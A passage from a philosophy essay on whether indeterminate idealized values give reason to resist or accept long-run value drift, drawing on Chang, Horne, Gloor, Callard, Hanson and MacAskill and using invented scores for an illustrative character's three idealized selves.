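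In *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification* (2024), Lohse used Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium to investigate when it could occur. Lohse's smaller 2023 study shows how the method works. It used 17 sentences: four general moral doctrines, twelve judgments about particular cases and one political conception of justice. Each doctrine could imply a particular judgment, contradict it or have no bearing on it, and the program chose among these at random. Agents began with random judgments about the particular cases and no view about the doctrines or the political conception, and revised their positions one sentence at a time.

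Lohse varied how the doctrines were related to the political conception and ran the process 70,000 times. Agents ended up accepting the conception in about 35 per cent of runs, but the rate depended heavily on those relations:

| Relation to the political conception | Acceptance if none of the four doctrines has it | Acceptance if all four have it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine implies it | 34% | 75% |
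| Doctrine has no bearing on it | 39% | 0% |
| Doctrine contradicts it | About 40% | 0% |

Doctrines with no bearing on the conception did badly because an agent who adopted one gained nothing by also accepting the conception. Even the 75 per cent rate is far from a consensus. If ten citizens each decided independently at that rate, all ten would accept the conception only about 6 per cent of the time. Citizens who share arguments wouldn't decide independently, so Lohse's larger study measured agreement within whole artificial societies. A society-wide consensus again required doctrines that supported the conception. Consensus within part of a society required only that none of the doctrines under debate contradicted the conception.

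These results suggest that an outlook can weaken a shared core by having no implications for the question. For example, a moral theory about what living people owe one another may imply nothing about a world without people. But Lohse's agents began with no judgments about politics, and he suggests that adding some might lead them to accept a political conception on its own merits. Most people already think agony is bad before they adopt any moral theory, so they could keep that judgment even if their theory implied nothing about it. Few people have such firm judgments about unconscious civilizations, so their verdicts on those would depend more on which theory they adopted.

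### Whether evils are easier to agree on than goods

People can recognize a terrible future without settling every question about value, just as they can recognize an acceptable one. The Happiness self scores mass misery 120 points below the guarded future, and the Plural goods and Continuity selves score it even further below on their own scales. Each self could change its views on friendship, freedom or tradition considerably and still reject mass misery.

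Shared biology also makes idealizations more likely to agree. Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and nearly everyone begins reflection with a strong dislike of pain. But selection gave people much more concern for themselves and their relatives than for strangers. Two people who both hate being in pain may differ greatly in how much they care about the pain of someone born a hundred thousand years later.

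Some of the present agreement that misery is bad also concerns only means. Most projects need healthy and willing people, so misery gets in the way of almost any goal. Once machines can do the work, people who opposed misery mainly because it was inefficient may stop objecting to it, just as agreement about health can give way to disagreement about bliss.

Two idealized selves who both condemn misery may still disagree about which futures contain it. A future might hold a trillion simple digital workers that avoid damage and send out distress signals when damaged. One self might think the workers are in agony, while another thinks they feel nothing and admires the complexity of what they build. Both could know exactly how the workers function and still disagree about whether such states count as suffering. Mixed futures are also hard to judge, because on some views about population, adding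 billions of contented people to a miserable world can make it indeterminate whether that world is worse than extinction. The selves agree most firmly about futures that are plainly and almost entirely miserable.

Even complete agreement among idealized selves could be unwelcome. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it would take over all his idealized selves as they became fully informed, whatever precautions they took. If the idea made them all indifferent to suffering, the core would no longer include the condemnation of misery. A subjectivist who thinks that what is valuable depends on what idealized selves agree on would then have no grounds for calling their indifference a mistake.

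## Settling indeterminate values by choice

Carlsmith thinks he could refuse to follow his idealized selves even if an infectious idea took over all of them. A friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that what the friend would become under certain conditions is just another fact about him, and the friend has to decide how to respond to it. If people are free to reject an idealized self, they may also be free to choose among several. Someone with indeterminate values could then make them determinate by deciding what to value.

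### Advisers instead of judges

Carlsmith borrows terms from Ruth Chang to contrast passive ethics, in which people try to match a standard that already exists, with active ethics, in which their choices help create one. He thinks many subjectivists are still passive, because they have replaced objective values with the verdicts of an idealized self but see those verdicts as something to discover.

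An idealized self can't always be passive in this way. Suppose that Ines should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. Then she should do whatever she would do in exactly this situation. She can find out what that is only by acting, but she wants to know what she should do before she acts. She will be stuck in this circle until she makes a choice that doesn't try to match anything. Carlsmith grants that theories based on desires may avoid the circle, since people often have desires without choosing them.

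He therefore treats idealized selves as possible advisers. He likes to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time, see other people's lives vividly and replay events with changes. He trusts the ghost partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is. He then imagines letting it copy itself, alter its mind and build a civilization of ghosts. He would readily defer to the early ghosts. As they became incomprehensible, judging whether they had gone astray would feel increasingly like a decision rather than a discovery.

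Ines could treat her Happiness, Plural goods and Continuity selves as advisers too, and decide which to listen to. But this gives her more freedom than she needs to settle the questions on which they disagree. If they have no authority until she grants it, she can also ignore what they agree on, such as that mass misery is worse than extinction. Likewise, Carlsmith's own idealized selves agree that torturing cats is wrong, but their agreement makes it a mistake only if he has already decided to listen to them. In another essay, he concedes that people who reject objective values find it harder than realists do to explain what it is to get value right.

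### Reasons created by commitment

In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang gives choice a narrower role. Most of a person's reasons are *given*, meaning she has them whatever she wills. They may come from objective facts about value or from her own desires. Sometimes these reasons *run out*, leaving her with no more reason to choose one option than another. On Chang's view, she can create a new reason by committing herself to some consideration, but only when her given reasons have run out.

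In Chang's example, someone is choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist. She has investigated both, taken advice and become practically certain that her reasons don't favour either. It would be odd to choose a career by tossing a coin, though she could choose between two dinners that way. Most people would keep thinking, although it is hard to see what more they could find out. Chang's explanation is that they have stopped looking for reasons and are deciding which reasons to create. The person might commit herself to the thrill of performing, or even to a cousin's whim that she join the circus, and she may then have most reason to join. Another person with the same given reasons could commit herself to philosophy.

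Suppose that someone must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and that her existing reasons don't settle which to do. She can settle it by willing some consideration to be a reason for one option, but not by willing an outcome. Willing the stranger's pain wouldn't give her more reason to cause it, and might even make that option worse.

Critics object that if people could create reasons by willing them, a Mafioso could give himself a reason to murder his rival. Chang replies that the Mafioso's given reasons already forbid the murder, so they haven't run out. Similarly, if Ines's given reasons all count against mass misery, she can't make it the right choice by committing herself to it. Chang's account, unlike Carlsmith's, therefore protects unanimous verdicts.

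It is less clear that the account helps with the guarded future and the happy drift. Chang believes that commitments have this power only when the options are on a par. If the two futures are on a par, Ines's given reasons favour neither, and she could settle the choice by committing herself to friendship or to tradition. But if it is indeterminate which future is better, she has most reason to choose one of them on each admissible idealization. Her reasons haven't run out on any of these idealizations, so by the rule of supervaluation it is false that they have run out. A defender could relax the condition and let Ines commit herself whenever her reasons don't *determinately* favour one option. She could then commit herself to the guarded future, but on the Happiness idealization she would be going against what she had most reason to do.

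### Appointing an ideal self

Horne doesn't require given reasons to run out, because on his account a person chooses among whole ideal selves. Before reaching this view, he considers letting the ideal selves vote. He suspects that some voting procedure would always produce an answer, and that the answer would often be moderate, because extreme selves would attract little support. But ordinary people could rarely work out how their ideal selves would vote. Even if Greenie learned that her ideal selves had chosen marine biology for her, she might not be moved, since they could have voted for it for contradictory reasons. Subjectivists usually want a closer connection between a person's reasons and what moves her.

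Horne prefers a model based on trusteeship. On this model, the ideal self with authority over a person is the one she would choose if she could see all the possible ideal selves. Like a trustee, this self acts on its own judgement of her interests rather than simply carrying out her present wishes. People already do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

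The actual person has the final say, even though her ignorance and inconsistency were the reason for idealizing. Horne defends this by pointing out that every candidate is already fully informed and consistent, so she can't appoint one that isn't. But he says she could still go wrong by appointing one self and then obeying another. Suppose Ines appoints her Plural goods self and spends ten years acting on its advice. Her ideal selves are now idealizations of someone who has made that commitment. If one of them still cares only about happiness, after considering the commitment and what she would lose by abandoning it, she may follow that self. But she can't justify switching by appealing to the Happiness self she had ten years earlier.

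The solution depends on there being a fact about whom Ines would choose. Horne recognizes that if this hypothetical choice is also indeterminate, the original problem remains. The choice may well be indeterminate, because someone would have to introduce Ines to her ideal selves in some order and in some amount of detail, and she might appoint the Happiness self only if she met it last. Carlsmith's Bob has the same problem, since the way he chose to reflect depended on his breakfast. Ines could avoid hypothetical choices by appointing a self today, but she would then be choosing from the few selves she can imagine, and she might imagine them badly.

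### Convictions and the wager on convergence

People can also settle their values gradually, by forming convictions. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, calls a person's values *under-defined* if all the facts about her don't identify a single set of values as hers. Some people would reflect with a very open mind and put off forming convictions, while others would protect those they already have. Gloor thinks neither approach is best for everyone. Even the most open-minded person has to make judgement calls about whom to reflect with and whether to enhance her mind. Her surroundings could also influence her. In a peaceful retreat, with the world's problems on pause, she might never feel the urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to helping others. She might also never reach a point where the answers seem obvious, however much she learned.

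Gloor therefore thinks that people who don't want under-defined values must at some point commit themselves. They may do this by adopting a *life goal*, which is something they pursue for its own sake, try to achieve as effectively as possible and protect from change. They can adopt one while knowing that equally thoughtful people would choose differently. Gloor compares them to an athlete who discovers that "fit" can describe a marathon runner's body or a sprinter's, and that nothing in the idea of fitness favours either. The athlete can still care deeply about running marathons.

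A well-known kind of argument favours waiting. If different ways of reflecting would converge, people who act on their present convictions could miss the values they would all reach. If they wouldn't converge, no outcome has a stronger claim than any other, so people lose nothing by deferring to reflection. The argument concludes that everyone should wager on convergence and defer.

Gloor objects that this works only for people without firm convictions. Suppose Ines is already devoted to bringing about a future rich in friendship and rates her options as follows. The numbers are invented.

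| | Reflection would converge | Reflection wouldn't converge |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to reflection | 100 | 30 |
| Act on her conviction | 40 | 100 |

If reflection wouldn't converge, deferring might lead her to give up friendship for values that are no more hers, and she counts that as a loss of 70. She should defer only if the chance of convergence is above about 54 per cent. If she had no convictions, the two numbers in the last column would be equal, and even a small chance of convergence would be a reason to defer.

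The table puts both possibilities on one scale, which assumes that Ines's conviction could matter as much if careful thinkers don't converge as a shared answer would if they do. Gloor defends this assumption by arguing that people who devote themselves to relieving poverty are moved by the people they help, and needn't care less about them when they learn that other careful thinkers would choose another cause.

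But the table measures the loss by the conviction in question. A member of a sect that values scripture above inquiry could fill it in the same way and conclude that she shouldn't inquire. Gloor would want her to understand the alternatives first, perhaps well enough to state them as their supporters would. Many sect members would fail this condition, but someone who had understood altruism perfectly before a novel turned her into an egoist would meet it.

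A commenter asked Gloor how anyone could safely form moral convictions while still confused about consciousness, and what would stop a persuasive argument from overturning them. Gloor replied that having a conviction means being very confident that one won't change one's mind, though one still might. Gloor was content to leave questions about consciousness for later, but thought people could already decide how much of their lives to devote to others. Questions about a civilization of digital workers also seem able to wait, unless someone has to act on them soon.

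### Could she just as well have chosen otherwise?

If Ines's decision makes the guarded future better relative to her, the opposite decision would have made the happy drift better. She would have been right either way, so she can't have chosen the guarded future *because* it was better.

Chang accepts that people have no reason to create one reason instead of another, but thinks this arbitrariness is objectionable only when it justifies doing something wrong. If people could have reasons only about how to tie their shoelaces, nobody would mind if someone created a reason to use a double loop. But how someone ties their shoelaces matters to hardly anyone else. By the standard of the Happiness self, choosing the guarded future gives up more than half of the available value, and the people who would have benefited get no say.

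In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's existing values, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and if it doesn't, she has acquired it by accident. If Ines's commitment followed from her present values, they would have been determinate already. Otherwise, her commitment would look like luck.

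Callard thinks there is a third possibility, which she calls *aspiration*. Someone who doesn't yet love music may take classes, practise and try to hear what her teacher hears, before she can say what is good about it. She is guided by the person she is trying to become, and her early efforts succeed or fail by that person's standard. This describes well how people come to care about new things, but it gives no basis for choosing between two future selves. Marta could aspire to love village life or city life, and each aspiration would come with its own standard.

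Callard's remarks on Sartre's student suggest a more modest answer. If the student already loves both his mother and his country, staying with his mother needn't be arbitrary, but it develops one of the two values he already had rather than creating a new one. Ines may be in the same position, since she already cares about happiness, friendship and tradition, and her decision gives one of them priority. That makes her choice much less like a coin toss, although she could still have prioritized another.

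### Committing on behalf of a civilization

The council that chooses the settlement's curriculum is also deciding for people who don't share Ines's values. Chang suggests in a note that institutions such as courts can create reasons when their given reasons run out, and perhaps a council can too. But suppose the two futures are on a par for 60 of the settlement's 100 adults, and the other 40 would prefer the happy drift however they reflected. The given reasons of those 40 haven't run out. The council can't settle their values for them, though it may be entitled to set a policy that they should obey, as a losing minority often should.

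Horne's trustee is also hard to find for a group. A person can trust an ideal self because it is a version of her, but nobody is a version of a whole settlement. Voting suits groups better than it suits Greenie, since real voters can learn the result and may accept it because the procedure was fair. However, the people who will live with the curriculum longest are not yet born, so they cannot vote on it.

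The settlers could still judge remote descendants by their commitment, even if the descendants disagree with it, but the commitment may not give those descendants any reason to act. Chang points out in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* that you don't have a reason to help every stranger who is fifty dollars short of the price of a Broadway ticket, but you may have one if he is your friend or your child. That reason depends on your relationship with him, so a passer-by doesn't share it. Promises create reasons through an existing norm that people should keep them, but the descendants will have promised nothing. They could adopt the settlers' commitment out of gratitude or admiration, but it would then guide them because they had chosen it.

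If people can make their values determinate by choosing, their descendants can too. The people of the happy drift could commit themselves to their own way of life, which would then be better relative to them, just as the guarded future is better relative to the settlers. The settlers have more power over what happens because they come first, but that doesn't give their choice more authority. Callard's account would even give the descendants more authority, though only if the settlers were trying to become like them.

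Gloor thinks people with different life goals should respect one another, much as political opponents can accept the same democratic process. But Gloor adds that giving people what they want is a much clearer aim when it is already settled who will exist. One curriculum would produce people committed to the guarded future, and the other people committed to the drift. A council that respected its descendants' commitments would let either group live as it wished, but would still have to decide which group to raise.

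## What indeterminacy does to the case for resisting value drift

Ines's selves disagree about whether the happy drift would be worse than the guarded future, whose people would keep roughly present values. A council that can't decide which descendants to raise might choose the guarded future to be safe, but if nothing settles that disagreement, it is hard to say what the council would protect by preventing the drift.

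### The case for resistance and the challenge to it

In *Value Deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argues for resisting value drift, in response to two writers who didn't much mind it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had remarked that human values have always changed and will go on changing. The economist Robin Hanson thought it "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. Nesov compares this attitude with that of people who believe death is inevitable and persuade themselves that it is also desirable. Nesov argues that value drift can be bad even if we can't prevent it. If later people have other values, they won't arrange the future as our values require, so it won't be as good as it could have been. Gradual change is easier to accept than sudden change, but it does as much damage in the end.

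It makes no difference that we will be dead by then. One participant in the discussion pointed out that nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life if it meant someone would torture their family a minute after they died.

Other participants objected. One asked whether "our values" meant those of modern, educated westerners or the few that all civilizations have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. Another observed that everyone's values change at puberty and that few adults regret it. A third wanted their values to change in response to how the future turned out, and counted this wish among their present values.

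Nesov can accept much of this, because a change that people would endorse on reflection needn't count as a loss. But this reply assumes there is a fact about what they would endorse. If the admissible idealizations of our values disagree about a drifted future, no fact makes that future worse by our standards, and someone who spends her life preventing it doesn't seem to be protecting anything.

That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the claim that she protects something is indeterminate rather than false. Part of Nesov's argument also still holds. Each of Ines's selves agrees that people with other values would be unlikely to bring about the best possible future. But each self has a different best future in mind, and a future guarded against drift may fall well short of that one too. By the Happiness self's standard, preventing the happy drift would be the loss that Nesov fears.

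### When drift might end badly

Nobody can let values drift and be sure of a happy result. Suppose that drift leads to the happy but alien future with probability *p*. Otherwise it leads to unconscious industry or mass misery, and industry is four times as likely as misery. Resistance, for now, is certain to secure the guarded future. On the invented scores used earlier, the bad outcomes average −16 for Happiness, −10 for Plural goods and 0 for Continuity. The expected scores for letting values drift are therefore:

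- Happiness: 90*p* − 16(1 − *p*)
- Plural goods: 60*p* − 10(1 − *p*)
- Continuity: 20*p*

| Option | Happiness | Plural goods | Continuity | Is resisting determinately better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, *p* = 0.3 | 16 | 11 | 6 | Yes |
| Drift, *p* = 0.5 | 37 | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Drift, *p* = 0.7 | 58 | 39 | 14 | No |
| Drift, *p* = 0.9 | 79 | 53 | 18 | No |
| Resist | 40 | 70 | 90 | |

If drift has an even chance of turning out well, all three selves would resist it. The Happiness self switches to favouring drift when that chance rises above about 53 per cent. At 70 per cent, it expects 58 from drifting and 40 from resisting. The other two selves would resist at any probability, because they prefer the guarded future even to a certain happy drift. The challenge therefore fails when drift is dangerous enough, because Ines's selves can all reject the gamble while disagreeing about its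 best outcome.

The threshold depends on what the bad outcomes are. The Happiness self would accept drift once *p* rose above 0.44 if they were all unconscious industry, but only above 0.71 if they were all mass misery.

Resisting drift is dangerous too, because a government that can hold a civilization's values steady can also oppress it. If resisting brought even a 2.5 per cent chance of mass misery, the Happiness self would expect 37 from resisting, no more than from drift at *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.3, it would tolerate up to about a 20 per cent chance of mass misery.

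The council could also make drift safer instead of stopping it. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the council can rule out mass misery, so that any drift that goes wrong ends in unconscious industry. The expected scores rise from about 58, 39 and 14 to 63, 43.5 and 17. Every self prefers this to leaving drift alone, although they disagree about whether to stop drift altogether. So Ines can have a settled reason to block routes to futures that all her selves condemn, even when she has no settled reason to oppose drift in general.

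### How likely drift is to turn out well

Christiano (2013) gave an optimistic answer in *Why might the future be good?*, arguing that natural selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care what society will be like in a thousand years do more to shape it than people who care only about themselves. Almost any long-term aim gives its holders a reason to survive and gather resources, so selection need not favour selfish aims over generous ones. In the past, parents could pass on their values only very imperfectly. If people could choose their successors' values, they could compete without giving up what they cared about. Christiano expected a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term values to be perhaps ten times worse, by Christiano's own values, than one shaped by those values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. That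 made avoiding disruption seem more urgent than changing what future people value.

*Should we expect the future to be good?* replies that fanatics care about the far future too. It uses the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population, x, changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is how fast the group's values spread and f̄ is the population average. In one example, people with roughly Christiano's values start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5, while a fanatical group starts at 0.2 per cent and spreads at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. The first group grows to just over a fifth of the population and then shrinks as the fanatics overtake it. These rates are only illustrations, and according to the essay it is implausible that any fanatical group would keep such an advantage for ever. But it is no more plausible that people with roughly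 Christiano's values would always spread faster than every fanatical group.

The same essay points out that people who doubt their own values have reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic. Fanatics have no such doubts, and people with purely short-term aims may remake an institution for private gain without considering the later effects. The people who take the indeterminacy of their values most seriously might therefore have the least influence over how values drift.

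Hanson's writings support more than one conclusion. *On Evolved Values* predicts that selection will eventually produce descendants who understand that what they value is having more descendants. This would apply to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under democracy as well as autocracy, because a powerful government would only change what helps people to reproduce. Hanson finds the prediction disturbing but sees no way to avoid it without almost stopping evolution. That would require a strong government over the whole civilization and might leave the civilization to rot, and he doesn't think avoiding the outcome is worth that. He allows that there might be stable conditions in which maximizing descendants also served other values. A future under those conditions might resemble the happy drift, but it might equally resemble unconscious industry.

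In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson sounds more inclined to resist. He argues that most possible cultures would be harsh and dysfunctional. Ours began as functional because selection between cultures was strong a few centuries ago, but it now changes quickly, and nobody controls the changes or checks their results. If that is right, *p* may be low, and Ines's selves might agree to resist drift of this kind.

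*Should we expect the future to be good?* concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on a good outcome. If the evidence allows any value of *p* between 0.4 and 0.8, Ines can't tell in practice whether her selves would agree. Better evidence about how values spread could help her tell, but it wouldn't help with the indeterminacy about the happy drift itself.

### Indeterminacy gives no reason to welcome drift

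If no fact makes the happy drift worse than the guarded future, no fact makes it better either. Nor are the two determinately equally good, so Ines can't dismiss the choice as unimportant. One participant in the discussion of *Value Deathism* noted that calling drift unacceptable and calling it business as usual are both value judgments. Maximality allows Ines to permit the happy drift, so Hanson's "ok" is defensible in that sense, but not as a verdict on every drift, because some drifted futures are determinately worse than the guarded one.

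Hanson makes his main argument for accepting change in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects the pace of that change to rise more than fiftyfold within about a century. So our descendants would soon have very different values even if nobody built advanced AI. Hanson also thinks people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance. People who could see the future clearly might therefore stop one change after another until progress ended. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay in Quillette, he argues that we must leave our artificial descendants free to choose what they become.

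This is a good reason to distrust a vote taken in alarm. But calling the changes "progress" assumes that they were improvements, and Hanson doubts that careful deliberation had much to do with them. If selection and fashion caused most of them, earlier people might have opposed some of the changes even after ideal reflection, and by their own standards they would have been right. We may be glad that they failed to stop the changes, but that doesn't show they would have been wrong to oppose them. *The Future of Values* observes that if past trends continue, distant descendants' values will seem as strange to us as ours would to our distant ancestors, but the fact that drift is normal doesn't make it good.

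When the two futures can't be ranked, a small loss from resisting drift doesn't make drift the better choice. If resistance took 5 points off every score, the guarded future would score 35, 65 and 85, and two of Ines's selves would still prefer it to the happy drift. Such losses matter more when the selves agree only narrowly. With *p* at 0.5, the same 5 points would make the Happiness self prefer drift.

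Rapid drift could also harm people who are alive now. Hanson (2012), in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, noted that as change speeds up, each lifetime contains more of it. Older people then have to live alongside younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike. They could have good reasons to want legal protection from their successors, regardless of their views about the far future.

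### Attachment to what already exists

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests a reason for resisting drift that doesn't require ranking whole futures. In the lecture *The Afterlife*, he holds that wanting a thing to survive comes close to being part of what it means to value it. Suppose Ines loves the settlement's songs. She will be sad if people forget them, and she has a reason to teach them to children. She can't be attached in the same way to the unknown songs that alien descendants may write. She therefore has a reason to preserve the old songs even if the new ones would be just as good, and even if her idealized selves can't agree about which civilization would be better.

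Subjectivists think that value comes from what people care about, so it is a weak objection to them that this only describes what people happen to care about. A more serious objection is that slaveholders were attached to their way of life too, so Ines's love of the songs needs to survive reflection. If it survives in two of her selves and the Happiness self is indifferent to the songs, she can follow the two without going against the third. But if keeping the songs alive required giving up a happier civilization, the Happiness self would object.

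Attachment also doesn't support a general policy of resisting value drift. Descendants might keep singing the songs or forget them, whether their values are familiar or very strange. Human beings have always made new things as well as kept old ones, so someone who loves humanity as it is may want its creativity to continue, even though nobody can predict the results. Ines's attachments give her a reason to ask a drifting civilization to look after certain things, but much less reason to stop the drift.

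### Keeping options open

Perhaps the council should put off the decision. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026) recommends aiming for a society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. Just as lost travellers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go, MacAskill suggests, a society can seek wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a very low risk of catastrophe, because these would help with almost any later aim. It should also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. MacAskill distrusts detailed plans for a perfect society because past ones now look dreadful. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), he added that permanently fixing today's best guesses could lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

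The argument works well against letting values drift carelessly. Suppose *p* is 0.5, and the council can wait until it learns where drift would lead. It will let the drift happen if the news is good and choose the guarded future otherwise. The expected scores for waiting are 65, 65 and 55, compared with 37, 25 and 10 for drifting blindly. All three selves prefer to wait, and waiting could lower every score by up to 28 points before any of them changed its mind.

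But waiting is not determinately better than choosing the guarded future now, which scores 40, 70 and 90. The Happiness self would gain 25 points by waiting, but the Plural goods self would lose 5 and the Continuity self 35, so maximality permits either course. Those two would choose the guarded future whatever the news was, so the information is no use to them, and by waiting they risk having the council act on it.

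Waiting also cannot reveal which self is right if nothing settles the matter. It might show that one self's view rests on a mistake, or give the council time to find a compromise that nobody had thought of. But the council may stop gaining from further thought while questions about the far future are still open.

Waiting also hands the decision to people whose values may have changed. A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Suppose somebody must make one irreversible decision within eight generations. The council measures its loss by the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it would make with its own values and full information. If it decides now, ignorance costs it 240. Each generation's research reduces that by 30, but each generation's values also move 2 units further from the council's. A decision made after *t* generations therefore costs the council

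30(8 − *t*) + (2*t*)².

The loss is 240 if the council decides now, 184 if the decision comes after four generations and 256 if it comes after eight. The council would like its successors to decide after four. But those successors would measure distance from their own values. For them, the loss would be 120 if they decided at once and only 64 if they left the decision to the last generation, so they would pass it on. The other later generations would pass it on too. The council can foresee this, so it decides immediately, with a loss of 240, even though a decision four generations later would have been better for it.

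The result depends on drift having a consistent direction. If each generation's values moved 2 units in a random direction, the expected squared distance would grow by only 4 per generation, reaching 32 by the end, and the council should leave the decision to the last generation. Selection pushes values in a consistent direction, so it gives a stronger reason to decide early than accidental drift does.

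The model also assumes that any movement away from the council's values is a loss. If descendants were moving towards the outlook of Ines's Happiness self, that self would see little reason to stop them, while her Continuity self would want to decide at once. If several idealizations are admissible, it can be indeterminate whether the council should trust its successors.

Keeping options open can also require a lot of control. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement, partly because how people first divide the resources of space could shape the future for a very long time. Somebody would have to stop anyone who wanted to leave early. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect centuries of reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself freeze a civilization's values. This warning seems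 right, though it doesn't show that unregulated competition is safer. The council therefore has to count the risk of lock-in among the disadvantages of delay.

### Locking values in

The surest way to resist drift would be to make the guarded future permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that this may become possible. Rulers have always died, and they have never been able to fix the next generation's values. A future government could write a constitution, train an advanced AI system to enforce it, and store copies of the system in many places. It could then reload the original to check that later versions hadn't changed. It might also design citizens who would never want to rebel.

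Hanson doubts that long life is enough to keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, and their values still change. MacAskill would reply that rulers needn't secure permanent power all at once. If they could stay in power for ten years, they might use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty. Six such terms, each twice as long as the last, would total 630 years.

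MacAskill also explains that people might feel obliged to lock in their values because failing to do so could seem reckless if fascists might take over later. But he notes that a fascist could argue the same way about liberals and communists. Similarly, Ines's Continuity self could use the argument to make the guarded future permanent, and her Happiness self could use it to make the happy drift permanent. The argument gives each self a reason to act first, but it doesn't give any of them authority over the others. Maximality would permit the council to lock in the guarded future, but the council couldn't truthfully claim to be carrying out Ines's idealized values, because it would be enforcing the ranking that two of her selves share against the third's.

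A permanent guarded future might also contain a mistake that all three selves would want to correct. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that present values include an error as serious as the acceptance of slavery, which would lower the score by 60 points on every scale. Locking those values in would then give expected scores of 34, 64 and 84. A constitution that later people could amend would let them fix the error, but it might also let the civilization drift unguided, with *p* at 0.5. If the chance of that is *r*, the expected scores are 40 − 3*r*, 70 − 45*r* and 90 − 80*r*. Every self prefers the amendable constitution as long as *r* is below 7.5 per cent. Above that, the Continuity self prefers to lock present values in, despite the risk of error.

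The council could instead lock in only a ban on futures that all of Ines's selves condemn, and leave everything else open. A ban on mass misery, for example, favours none of her three selves over the others. In a passage that Hanson quotes, MacAskill describes a *lock-in paradox*, in which a society may have to fix some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later. But MacAskill warns that a world which began by agreeing on a few minimal moral rules might end up locked into many more. He also thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, so an authority created to prevent misery could cause it.

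With *p* at 0.7, unguided drift has a 6 per cent chance of ending in mass misery, and the ban would turn those cases into unconscious industry. Ines's three selves would all still support the ban if the chance of the enforcing authority itself causing mass misery was below about 3.4 per cent.
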